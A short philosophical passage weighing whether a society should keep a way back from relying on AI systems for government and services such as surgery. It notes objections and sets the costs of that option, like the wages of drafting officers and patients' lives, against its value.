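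The agreement isn't universal. A utilitarian who was confident that AI systems would always govern better might think the way back is a waste of money, or a danger if foolish people might use it. Someone who agreed with Nozick might say that a people may bind itself if every member consents. Anyone who thinks that a loss nobody complains about is not a loss need not try to prevent it.

The sacrifice needed to keep a way back from relying on AI varies a great deal. Keeping all the town's drafting officers would cost 2 million dollars a year, or 50 dollars per resident. If AI made surgery safer, but surgeons had to do one operation in ten without it to keep up their skills, some of those patients would die to preserve an option that later people might never use. Their families would have grounds for complaint, even if nobody in the AI-run future ever did.
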